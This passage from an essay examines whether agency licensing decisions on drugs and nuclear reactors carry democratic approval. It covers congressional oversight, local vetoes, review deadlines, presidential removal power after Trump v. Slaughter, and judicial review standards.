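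Expanded access handles this better than an open market would. Officials can refuse a request that would interfere with a trial, and a company can generally recover its costs but not make a profit. Companies therefore still need approval to profit from a drug, though this limit makes some of them unwilling to supply it at all, as the Abigail Alliance complained. The Right to Try Act also protects trials by excluding patients who could join one, but it largely keeps the FDA from using patients' results when it reviews the drug. The agency did not use outcome data for any of the drugs it has listed, so it learned almost nothing from the risks those patients took.

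Other people may also have to pay for the patient's drug. Naci and colleagues estimate that early cancer drugs cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The right Flanigan defends doesn't include a right to have others pay. But if public insurance must cover whatever the FDA approves, taxpayers have an interest in what the agency approves, even when only the patient risks her health.

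### From a right of access to a veto

Flanigan herself does not extend this view to drugs that endanger other people. She would let the government restrict antibiotics, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that can kill someone who never took the drug. She also supports compulsory vaccination, because an infected person can pass a disease to others who have not agreed to the risk.

A reactor is even less of a private choice, since everyone nearby shares the risk. Each neighbor therefore has a veto under the same principle that gives a dying patient access to a drug. That many vetoes would block almost everything, so in practice the town or the state has to hold a single veto.

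Finland has tried this approach. Its 1987 nuclear law gave local votes real weight, because the government could approve a major nuclear facility in principle only if the host municipality agreed. Parliament then had to ratify the government's decision. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for the country's spent fuel. Parliament ratified the plan the next year by 159 votes to 3.

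The United States gave Nevada a weaker veto over a similar store at Yucca Mountain. A 1982 law let a state object to a site but let Congress override the objection by a simple majority in each house. Nevada objected in April 2002, and Congress overrode it within about three months. Nevada continued to oppose the store, and it never opened. A defender of the override can point out that if every state could refuse the waste, it would stay beside the reactors, where other people bear the risk.

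Who gets a say in a local veto also depends on where officials draw the boundary. Seven members of Eurajoki's council voted against the spent fuel store and had to accept it, while people in the next municipality had no vote. The Kalkar plant stood near the Dutch border, and a vote confined to the German town would have left out Dutch families who lived closer to the reactor than most Germans did. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so most of the people who will live near it have not been born and cannot vote.

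## Whether legislatures keep control after they delegate

When Congress overrode Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain, its members voted on a single hazardous site, and voters could find out how members voted. Congress almost never votes on a license. Anyone who defends a license as the legislature's own decision therefore has to show what legislators can do after they delegate. If they can correct an agency that strays, leaving "adequate protection" undefined does less harm, because members who leave the NRC alone are accepting what it does. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe scholars as divided over whether legislators can do this. Some assume that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegation amounts to abdication. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent abdication.

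### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that scholars who had long criticized Congress for neglecting to supervise agencies were looking for the wrong kind of supervision. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives outsiders access to information and a right to object, then waits for complaints. Legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on decisions that bother nobody, while a member who answers a complaint earns the gratitude of whoever made it. Congress might therefore hold few hearings because there is little to complain about.

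McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast added a second argument in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (1987). They argued that legislators can steer an agency in advance by deciding who takes part, what officials must publish before they act, and who has to prove what. For example, the drug law of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug works. Congress thereby made refusals more likely whenever the evidence was doubtful, and its members did not need to know anything about a particular drug. But an approval standard has limits, and "substantial evidence" did not stop the FDA from approving aducanumab on a rationale its advisory committee had never considered.

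Fire-alarm oversight also depends on someone noticing a problem. A company knows at once when its application stalls, and it can afford a lobbyist, but a patient who will suffer a fatal bleed three years after approval doesn't know she has reason to complain. Even when someone does complain, legislators may not respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know much more about the procedures than about when individual legislators step in.

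A survey of state administrators gives another reason for doubt. Woods found that administrators reported less influence by elected officials over rules when agencies had to carry out risk assessment, economic impact analysis or, especially, cost-benefit analysis. Legislatures may impose such analysis on the agencies they already find hardest to control, which would produce the same pattern. But a detailed study may also make it easier for an agency official to refuse a politician's request.

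### The Fermi reactor and the mandatory hearing

For three decades, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusual power over nuclear licensing. Congress set it up in 1946, with nine members from each house, and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1956 a company led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The Commission's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe. The Commission kept the report from the public, but one commissioner mentioned it to Congress. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, protested, but the Commission still issued the construction permit.

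In 1957 Congress wrote the advisory committee into law, made its reports public, and required a hearing on reactor applications even when nobody objected. The alarm changed the procedure for later reactors but did not stop the Fermi plant. Labor unions challenged the plant's permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The joint committee's weakness was that its members had become nuclear power's main champions in Congress as well as its supervisors. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several committees, each of which can now leave an awkward problem to the others. Even so, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, often in response to alarms, and that chairs use this monitoring to impress interest groups and constituents. Selin (2023), in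 *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But a hostile hearing doesn't oblige an agency to change anything, so the number of hearings is a better measure of congressional attention than of control.

The NRC still holds the hearing that Congress created in 1957, but it has changed what happens there. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes staff presenting evidence from evaluations they had finished months earlier. The institute, which favors nuclear power, calls the process defunct. The Atomic Energy Act requires the hearing but does not specify how the NRC must conduct it or what findings the NRC must make. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect in May, dropped a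 list of environmental findings that the agency's predecessor had adopted in 1972 after losing a court case. That list had required the presiding officer to weigh a plant's costs and benefits independently and judge whether the staff's environmental review was adequate.

In June 2026 the agency also moved the hearing from near the end of its review to the beginning. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Modernizes Reactor Licensing Hearings, Moves Public Input Earlier in Process* (2026), this lets the public contribute when its views can be most informative. But nobody can use the hearing to question the staff's conclusions, because it now takes place before the staff reaches them. Neighbors who qualify as parties can still question those conclusions in a contested hearing.

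The NRC can't abolish the mandatory hearing because that requires a statute. A House bill, the *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act* (2025), would abolish it. According to Hill Heat's (2026) preview of a June hearing on the bill, the act would also confirm that the agency may use informal procedures for any hearing it holds. Congress therefore still decides whether there is a hearing, but for now it leaves the agency to decide how much the hearing can accomplish.

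### The ADVANCE Act

In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its priorities but did not change the approval standard. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to the responsible committees, reproduces the instruction. Congress gave the agency a year to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The new statement also had to be consistent with the NRC's existing duty to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

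According to *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), the agency at first argued that "efficiency" in the act meant the same as in the principles it adopted in 1991. On that reading, it would have had little to change. Joslin and colleagues expect courts to read the word as requiring a cost-benefit analysis. Some of the safety margins engineers add to a design might then be hard to justify, because they cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. If so, Congress has changed how much risk the public will bear without voting on any level of risk.

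The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its new mission statement on January 24, 2025. The statement says the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, and it no longer includes the words "adequate protection". In the NRC's *NRC Approves Updated Mission Statement* (2025), Chairman David Wright said Congress had directed the agency to be "an enabler" while keeping to the core principles of the Atomic Energy Act.

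Guidance for staff followed in May 2025. Under it, safety and security are still the starting point for every decision, and staff should also consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong, keep up with the pace of society's needs, and accept mistakes as part of learning. The agency developed measures of its programs' performance, including timeliness, for use from fiscal year 2026. In March 2026 it proposed faster contested hearings, partly because the act sets time limits for them, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

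This is good evidence that legislators can influence even an agency's daily work, but weaker evidence that they can do so alone. President Trump had taken office four days before the commissioners adopted the statement, and his executive order of May 2025 required many of the later changes. Congress and the president wanted the same thing, so the episode can't show which of them the agency was following. A mission statement also doesn't determine whether an application is approved. To show that the act changed licensing itself, researchers would have to find applications that the NRC approved, or approved sooner, because of it.

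### Deadlines, fees and drug safety

Congress can also control when an agency decides. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) calls this a basic tool that scholars had surprisingly neglected. Congress can suggest a time frame, set a binding deadline, or add a penalty for missing it (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Delay*). People harmed by a delay can sue, but only over an action the law requires the agency to take.

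The drug statute's 180-day limit has mattered less than the review goals the FDA accepted in exchange for industry fees. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency promises to decide 90 percent of them on time. The goal was originally 12 months and later fell to 10, with 6 for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet these goals. Even so, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

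The FDA has a strong reason to keep its promise, because its power to collect the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027. By 2008 the fees paid about half the cost of reviewing new drugs. Congress ordinarily has to pass a law to change what an agency does, but the FDA needs a new law to keep collecting the fees, and members can attach other demands to it. Members can't easily refuse to renew the fees, though, because the FDA would lose reviewers and patients would wait longer for drugs. The agency also negotiates the goals with drug companies before Congress votes, which is one reason critics see the fees as a source of capture.

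In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggesting that the deadlines reduced drug safety. Using approval dates going back to 1950, they found that after 1992 the FDA approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. They also checked which drugs it later withdrew for safety reasons or gave a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. They reported such problems for 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3 percent of the others.

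The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the agency's list had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. If four of the 13 did not belong in the near-deadline group, that group's rate would drop to about 10 percent.

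Rushed reviews might explain the difference, but so might the fact that the most doubtful applications take longest to review, since they could cluster near a deadline even if nobody hurried. Drugs approved shortly after a deadline are a fairer comparison because their reviews were slow too. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found decisions clustering before deadlines and linked the time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. With cleaner data, they found the link to safety neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, but the criticism is specific enough to leave the safety effect in doubt.

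The evidence for the bunching looks solid, and it shows that Congress changed how officials behaved. If the deadlines also made some approvals less careful, Congress caused that without choosing it, because members voted for faster reviews but did not vote on how many extra safety problems to accept in return.

### Why one house can no longer veto a decision

Until 1983, many statutes let one or both houses of Congress cancel an official's actions, including individual decisions, by a vote that didn't need the president's signature. In 1980, for instance, the NRC refused to license a shipment of uranium fuel to India, and President Carter overrode the refusal. The law let Congress block the shipment if both houses voted to do so. The House voted to block it, but the Senate sided with Carter, 48 to 46, so the shipment could proceed.

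The Supreme Court ended these vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had let him stay in the country. The House then voted to reverse that decision, as the statute allowed. The Court held that a vote which changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or give up control to the agencies.

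The ruling made it much harder for Congress to reverse an agency's decision. Before it, a majority of the House could stop a decision under such a statute. Now both houses must agree and the president must sign, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto, and presidents seldom sign bills that reverse their own officials. Still, the old veto was seriously flawed as a check on licensing. Chadha had won his case on the evidence before a judge, and the House overturned the result without hearing him. A drug company that had met the legal standard could have lost its approval in the same way.

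The Congressional Review Act of 1996 follows the procedure that *Chadha* requires. Agencies send their new rules to Congress, which has a limited time to cancel one by passing a resolution that senators can't filibuster. In the act's first twenty years, Congress canceled one rule. In 2017 it canceled more than a dozen, because a new president was willing to sign resolutions canceling his predecessor's rules. A license for a single plant is ordinarily an order, not a rule, so the act wouldn't normally cover it. In 2025, however, Congress used the act to cancel waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office had said that the waivers were not rules.

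The proposed REINS Act would go further by stopping a major rule from taking effect unless both houses approved it and the president signed. The House has passed versions of the bill several times. The Act would make legislators responsible for expensive rules, since a rule would fail if they did nothing. But "major" mostly means that a rule affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, and the White House budget office found that the NRC's 2026 rule on mandatory hearings was not major. That rule could therefore have taken effect without a REINS vote, even though it affects what a reactor's neighbors can expect from a hearing.

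### Embryos, a budget rider and a vote in Parliament

Congress can control an agency more quickly through its budget. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) describes a rider on the FDA's annual funding that has barred the agency since 2016 from acknowledging any application to test a treatment that produces heritable genetic changes. Because the FDA can't receive these applications, the 30-day wait required before human trials never begins.

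Legislators meant the rider to block the editing of human embryos, but it also blocked mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. In one form of the treatment, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilized egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. In February 2016 an expert panel concluded that American trials could ethically go ahead under certain conditions. The FDA immediately responded that the budget law prohibited such trials, according to *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy*.

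The agency obeyed the rider at once, so Congress was certainly in control. It is less clear that Congress had decided against mitochondrial donation, because the rider sits in a bill that also funds farm programs, and a member who votes for the bill may never have heard of the treatment. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House bill for 2027 repeats the rider and that the accompanying committee report contains 143 provisions about the FDA. These provisions have no legal force, but agencies are expected to comply, partly because the committee will also write next year's budget.

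British legislators took up the same treatment openly. *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes the process. When Parliament revised its embryo law in 2008, it kept the treatment illegal but allowed ministers to propose regulations permitting it later. An expert panel then reviewed the science three times and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe. An independent ethics council backed it, and the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), ran a public consultation. On February 3, 2015, the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. The House of Lords also approved them three weeks later, voting 280 to 48 against an attempt to block them.

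Parliament had decided whether doctors could make this kind of heritable change, and for what purpose. It left individual cases to the HFEA, which licenses the clinic and then decides whether each patient may have the treatment. Only women at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease qualify. By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients (HFEA 2025).

The Newcastle clinic published its first results that month. Eight of 22 patients who received the treatment became pregnant, compared with 16 of 39 who had their embryos tested for the disease instead, according to Live Science's *8 babies spared from potentially deadly inherited diseases*. Seven women had given birth to eight babies, and one pregnancy was continuing. Newcastle Hospitals reported that none of the babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease. The treatment had cut the level of faulty DNA by 95 to 100 percent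 in six of them and by 77 to 88 percent in the other two, according to MedBound Times (2025). The oldest child was just over two, so the results can't yet show how they will fare as adults.

Critics said Parliament had rushed. Craven and colleagues, who belong to the team that developed the treatment, answer that the debate had lasted 17 years. A better criticism, made in Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, is that the public learned little between the vote and 2025, beyond a 2023 newspaper report of an unspecified number of births. The HFEA published its decisions on individual patients, but legislators who wanted to know whether the treatment worked had to wait ten years.

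The British design ties a license much more clearly to an elected body than "adequate protection" does. Members voted on a named treatment after the main ethical objections had been aired, and the regulator's discretion starts from that decision. The design suits a narrow technology that develops slowly. No legislature could hold a seven-year inquiry for every new drug, but one could for a new class of treatment or a new kind of reactor.

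### What would count as control

If the NRC licenses a plant and nobody in Congress objects, NRC officials may have correctly judged what members would accept, or perhaps no member was paying attention. Nobody would object in either case, so researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different results.

Weingast and Mark Moran tried this in 1983 with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. They found that the kinds of cases it brought followed the views of the senators who oversaw it, even without a new statute. The political scientist Terry Moe objected that they had given too little attention to other influences, including the president and the agency's own leaders. A similar study of licensing could look at midterm elections, when control of a committee may change while the president, the statute and most of the agency's leaders stay the same.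 If the agency then became noticeably stricter or more lenient, as the new majority wanted, Congress would probably be the reason.

In most of the cases people cite, including the Fermi reactor and the ADVANCE Act, Congress acted, so these cases can't show how often it does nothing. A random sample of licenses would be more useful. For each, researchers could record who complained, whether a legislator took up the complaint, and whether the agency changed its decision. If companies complaining of delay usually got results, and injured patients or reactor neighbors seldom did, Congress would have more control over how fast agencies work than over how much danger they allow.

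Researchers could also ask members of the congressional committees that oversee the NRC how much extra cancer risk the agency's safety goals permit. A member who can't say whether the increase is closer to 0.1 percent or 10 percent has not accepted that risk by leaving the NRC alone.

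## Whether a licensing agency should be independent of the president

Members of Congress may not know how much risk the NRC permits, but the president can also supervise it. The president appoints the commissioners, and a president who could also fire them at will would have strong influence over their decisions. Some scholars think this influence is what makes an agency democratic. Others fear that presidents would use it to reward friends and punish enemies, so that a license would depend on whether the president favored the applicant.

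### The president as the link to voters

Elena Kagan made the best-known case for presidential control in "Presidential Administration", a 2001 article she wrote after working in Bill Clinton's White House. She argued that agencies answer to the public best when the president openly directs them, because the whole country votes for president and nearly everyone knows who holds the office. Few voters could name an NRC commissioner. Kagan also thought a president could make agencies act faster and more consistently. She read most statutes that give power to a cabinet secretary as letting the president direct that secretary, but she accepted that Congress could put a commission outside the president's control.

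Supporters of the unitary executive theory deny that Congress may make a licensing agency independent of the president. The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, so in their view he must be able to fire anyone who uses part of it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) quotes James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence", in which officials of every rank depend on the president and the president depends on the community. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this chain lets the people know whom to blame "and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

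Presidential control gives voters only a weak check on licensing. A voter has one vote for president every four years, and taxes or a war will usually matter more to her than how the NRC treated a reactor. Voters can't vote out a second-term president, although they can punish his party. But they can't vote out an NRC commissioner either, so a defender of presidential control can say that a weak check is better than none.

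The law professor Lisa Bressman raises a deeper objection to presidential control in *Beyond Accountability* (2003). Suppose a president has an agency refuse a company's license because its owner backed his opponent, and most voters approve. The refusal is accountable to the majority, but it is still arbitrary. Bressman argues that the Constitution's checks and balances exist partly to prevent arbitrary government, so an agency needs more than popular backing to be legitimate. She adds that, under the presidential control model, courts are expected to respect agencies' policy choices because an elected president stands behind them. That would weaken court review, one of the main protections against arbitrary decisions.

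One remedy is for agencies to adopt standards that limit their own discretion. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an agency could save a vague statute this way, but the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning two years later. Bressman thinks the idea had merit, and that ordinary administrative law could achieve much the same thing. For reactors, the NRC would have to say in advance what "adequate protection" requires, which it declined to do in 1990. If the commission committed itself to a figure, it would find it harder to favor one of two similar plants.

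Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with Roberts in *Slaughter*, gave an example of the danger in his concurring opinion. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, objected to a television host's remarks and suggested there would be "additional work" for the agency if the companies took no action. But Gorsuch counts the FCC as an independent agency, so independence did not prevent the threat.

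### Fixed terms, party balance and removal for cause

The NRC has five commissioners, who serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The statute lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a new president usually has to work with some of the previous president's appointees.

Congress had used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of its members, William Humphrey, in 1933 for opposing his policies, without alleging any of those faults. Humphrey died during the lawsuit over his dismissal, and in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled for his estate. It reasoned that Congress could protect the FTC's members because the agency's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created many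 more independent agencies. But a rule against removal can protect partisans as well as experts. Gorsuch points out that Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with ties to the lumber industry, and that he seems to have owed his job more to party loyalty than to expertise.

Independence may also shift influence to Congress. Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, one of the dissenting justices, in which she wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to "enhance Congress's own authority" over it. This may be a point in favor of independence for anyone who thinks a license should carry out the legislature's decision.

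The FDA is part of a cabinet department and has none of these protections. The president can fire at will both the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who holds the legal power to approve drugs, and the FDA commissioner. Few people would say that drugs need less protection from politics than reactors do, so the difference comes more from how Congress set up each agency than from any theory of democratic approval.

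### Political pressure on the FDA

In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed with her reviewers that the drug was safe and effective for girls of all ages who could become pregnant. On December 7, Health and Human Services Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her, saying the manufacturer had not studied the youngest of these girls. President Obama said he had no part in the decision but supported it. In 2013 a federal judge called Sebelius's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified and ordered the FDA to lift the age limit. The agency approved sales to all ages that June.

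In 2020 the FDA faced pressure to authorize hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had been promoting as a treatment for COVID-19. On March 28 the agency authorized emergency use of the national stockpile's supply for hospitalized patients who could not join a trial. The law requires only that a product "may be effective" to receive an emergency authorization, and the evidence was thin even by that standard. Rick Bright, a federal official who had asked for the authorization, later said that political appointees had pushed for wide access to the drug. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after a large trial found no benefit.

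The earlier episode fits Kagan's argument better. Sebelius, a cabinet member, made the decision openly eleven months before a presidential election, so voters who objected knew whom to hold responsible. In 2020 the FDA signed the authorization, so voters could not easily tell how responsible the president was for it. Presidential control makes an agency accountable only if the president's part in a decision is public. Bressman would still point out that deciding openly didn't make Sebelius's reasons any better.

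### The White House and the NRC since 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review, as cabinet departments had done since the 1980s. He also told them to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The review covers rules, not individual licenses, but an official interpretation of "adequate protection" could affect every reactor application. A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 has a section on complying with the order.

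That May, Trump signed a second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It criticizes the agency for guarding against "the most remote risks" without considering the downsides of such caution. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running, and enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the agency can recover. The NRC also had to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, working with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up to cut staff and spending.

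Trump instructed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that radiation has no safe dose and that harm rises in proportion to exposure, a model he called flawed. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 1 person in 100. Under the proportional model, a dose of 1 unit gives cancer to 1 person in 10,000, so an accident that exposes a million people to that dose causes 100 cancers. If doses below 10 units are harmless, it causes none. Scientists can study which model is closer to the truth, but someone must choose what to assume while they disagree. Dropping the proportional model would make the NRC's cancer objective easier to meet, even if the 0.1 percent figure stayed the same.

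The NRC said it would comply with White House directives, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025). Three weeks after signing the overhaul order, Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the agency under President Biden. Hanson had about four years left in his term, and the White House did not allege any of the statutory grounds for removing him.

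The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a progress table from March 2026, lists 28 rulemakings, three of them completed. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations, the rule on designs that other departments have already tested, came in October. Trump had wanted the NRC to look "solely" at risks that arise from a design's new use. The final rule is more cautious, since applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards.

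Later that month the agency finished its rule on contested hearings, which sets up three tracks and aims to resolve the simplest cases in about six months, as Newsroom America reported. The November rule on the advisory committee repeats the president's phrase "truly novel or noteworthy". Larger changes took longer. The licensing rewrite Patel described was still a proposal in July. In September, about two months before the president's deadline of November 23, the NRC announced a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight, which Law360 describes in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

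### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, which are all executive powers, so its members must be removable at will.

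In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy first among the subjects that Congress and past presidents had agreed to keep at a distance from party politics. More than a dozen presidents had accepted independent agencies, so in her view the Court was overriding a democratic choice. Roberts replied that a popular arrangement can still be unconstitutional, as the legislative veto was in *Chadha*.

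The Court did not rule on the NRC. Ari Peskoe of Harvard makes a similar point about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity markets, in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). The ruling does not explicitly end FERC members' protection from being fired, and the question may not be settled until a president fires one who then sues. But the NRC also writes binding rules and decides cases, so it is hard to see how a fired NRC commissioner could win.

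The justices left open an exception for the Federal Reserve, and in a separate case they declined to let Trump remove one of its governors for now, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court connected this exception to the national banks of the early republic. Arguing that reactor safety needs just as much distance from politics would therefore not be enough to win the NRC the same exception, because the NRC has no predecessor from that period.

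The rest of the NRC's structure remains in place for now. The Court has usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force, so the agency would keep its powers, its five seats and its limit on party membership. But Justice Sotomayor warned that a president can get around a party limit by firing everyone from the other party. The NRC needs only three members to act, and all three may come from one party, so a president could leave the other two seats empty.

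### Whether independence changes decisions

One FERC decision suggests that job protection may help commissioners resist a president. In January 2018 FERC unanimously rejected an Energy Department plan to favor coal and nuclear plants, although Trump had appointed four of its five members. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor whom Clark and colleagues interviewed, strongly doubts that FERC would resist a president in this way again. But the 2018 commissioners might have voted the same way without job protection. The NRC's promise to comply in May 2025 suggests that protection may not be enough, since *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. But the Supreme Court had just let Trump keep members of two other boards out of office while they sued, so the NRC's commissioners had reason to doubt their protection.

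Researchers could test whether independence reduces favoritism by comparing how often and how quickly donors to the president's party and other applicants got what they wanted from many agencies. If it does, donors should have had less of an advantage at independent agencies than at cabinet departments before 2025, and their advantage at the formerly independent agencies should grow afterwards. Comparing the NRC's decisions before and after the ruling would be a weaker test, because the president's order and the ADVANCE Act changed the agency's work in the same period. Researchers could also count the cases in which appointees overrode their career staff, as Sebelius did, but a low count could mean that the staff had learned to recommend what the president wanted.

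### What Congress can still do

Congress can write procedures into law. Trump's order cut the NRC's advisory committee to "the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory duties but did not abolish it, because Congress had made it permanent in 1957. To protect more of such a committee's work from a president, Congress would have to say which applications the committee must review and what its reports must cover. Congress could also narrow the approval standard, which would leave a president less to decide.

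Protecting officials from removal is harder. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, but it can't keep a commissioner in office. Congress could strengthen the job security of the engineers and doctors who review applications, which matters more now that the administration has made it easier to fire people in tens of thousands of career positions, but it isn't clear how much protection the Court would allow. The justices suggested that a body with only investigative and advisory powers might not exercise executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a committee that publishes its opinion of each application, as long as someone else grants the license. The same limits would apply to an independent AI agency of the kind some senators have proposed.

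Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Taking the power back is difficult because a president can veto the bill. Congress can still use its control of spending. It could also make any new grant of licensing power expire, much as Lowi suggested, so that a president who wanted to keep the power would have to bargain for it. But if the ban on unlicensed reactors expired along with the power to license them, a stalemate over renewal would leave reactors unregulated. If the ban remained, nobody could get a license for a new reactor.

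## Whether courts are an effective check on licensing decisions

Federal judges serve for life, and even a president who controls the NRC or the FDA can't tell them how to rule. Anyone with a right to sue can ask a court to set aside a license or the denial of one. Judges ordinarily consider whether the statute gave the agency the power it used, whether the agency followed the required procedures, and whether it gave reasons that fit the evidence. Congress has exempted a few kinds of decision, such as export-control orders, from most of this review.

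Judges work from the record, the documents the agency had when it decided, so they normally don't consider a study published later. If they find a flaw in the decision, they usually return the case to the agency, which may reach the same result with a better explanation. Judges don't ask whether the risk is worth taking, but they need some view of how much evidence is enough to check whether the agency's reasons fit the evidence. The leading cases differ widely on how much is enough.

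### How much proof an agency needs

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. People also took in lead from food, water and paint, so nobody could show how much harm came from car exhaust alone. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a law against endangering people aims to prevent harm, so the agency could act on suggestive evidence without waiting for proof.

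Two of the judges who voted to uphold the order disagreed about how courts should check such decisions. Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough science to tell whether an agency had reasoned sensibly. David Bazelon called judges "technically illiterate" and thought they should instead require agencies to use procedures that would expose weak evidence.

The Supreme Court was more demanding in the *Benzene* case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and the agency assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, but it had not shown how dangerous the old limit was. Five justices struck down the new limit. Four of them held that the agency first had to find a significant risk, because a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. The fifth thought Congress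 had delegated too much power to the agency.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death might well be significant and that a 1 in a billion chance clearly would not be. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the NRC's cancer objective of 1 in 500,000 a year falls between them. The agency therefore still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, but it must also estimate the risk.

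In both cases an agency was restricting something already in use, so it had to justify the restriction. Under a licensing statute, the applicant must instead show that the product meets the standard. A court reviewing a refusal asks only whether the agency reasonably found the applicant's evidence too weak, so a refusal is much easier to defend than a ban.

### The waste that would never leak

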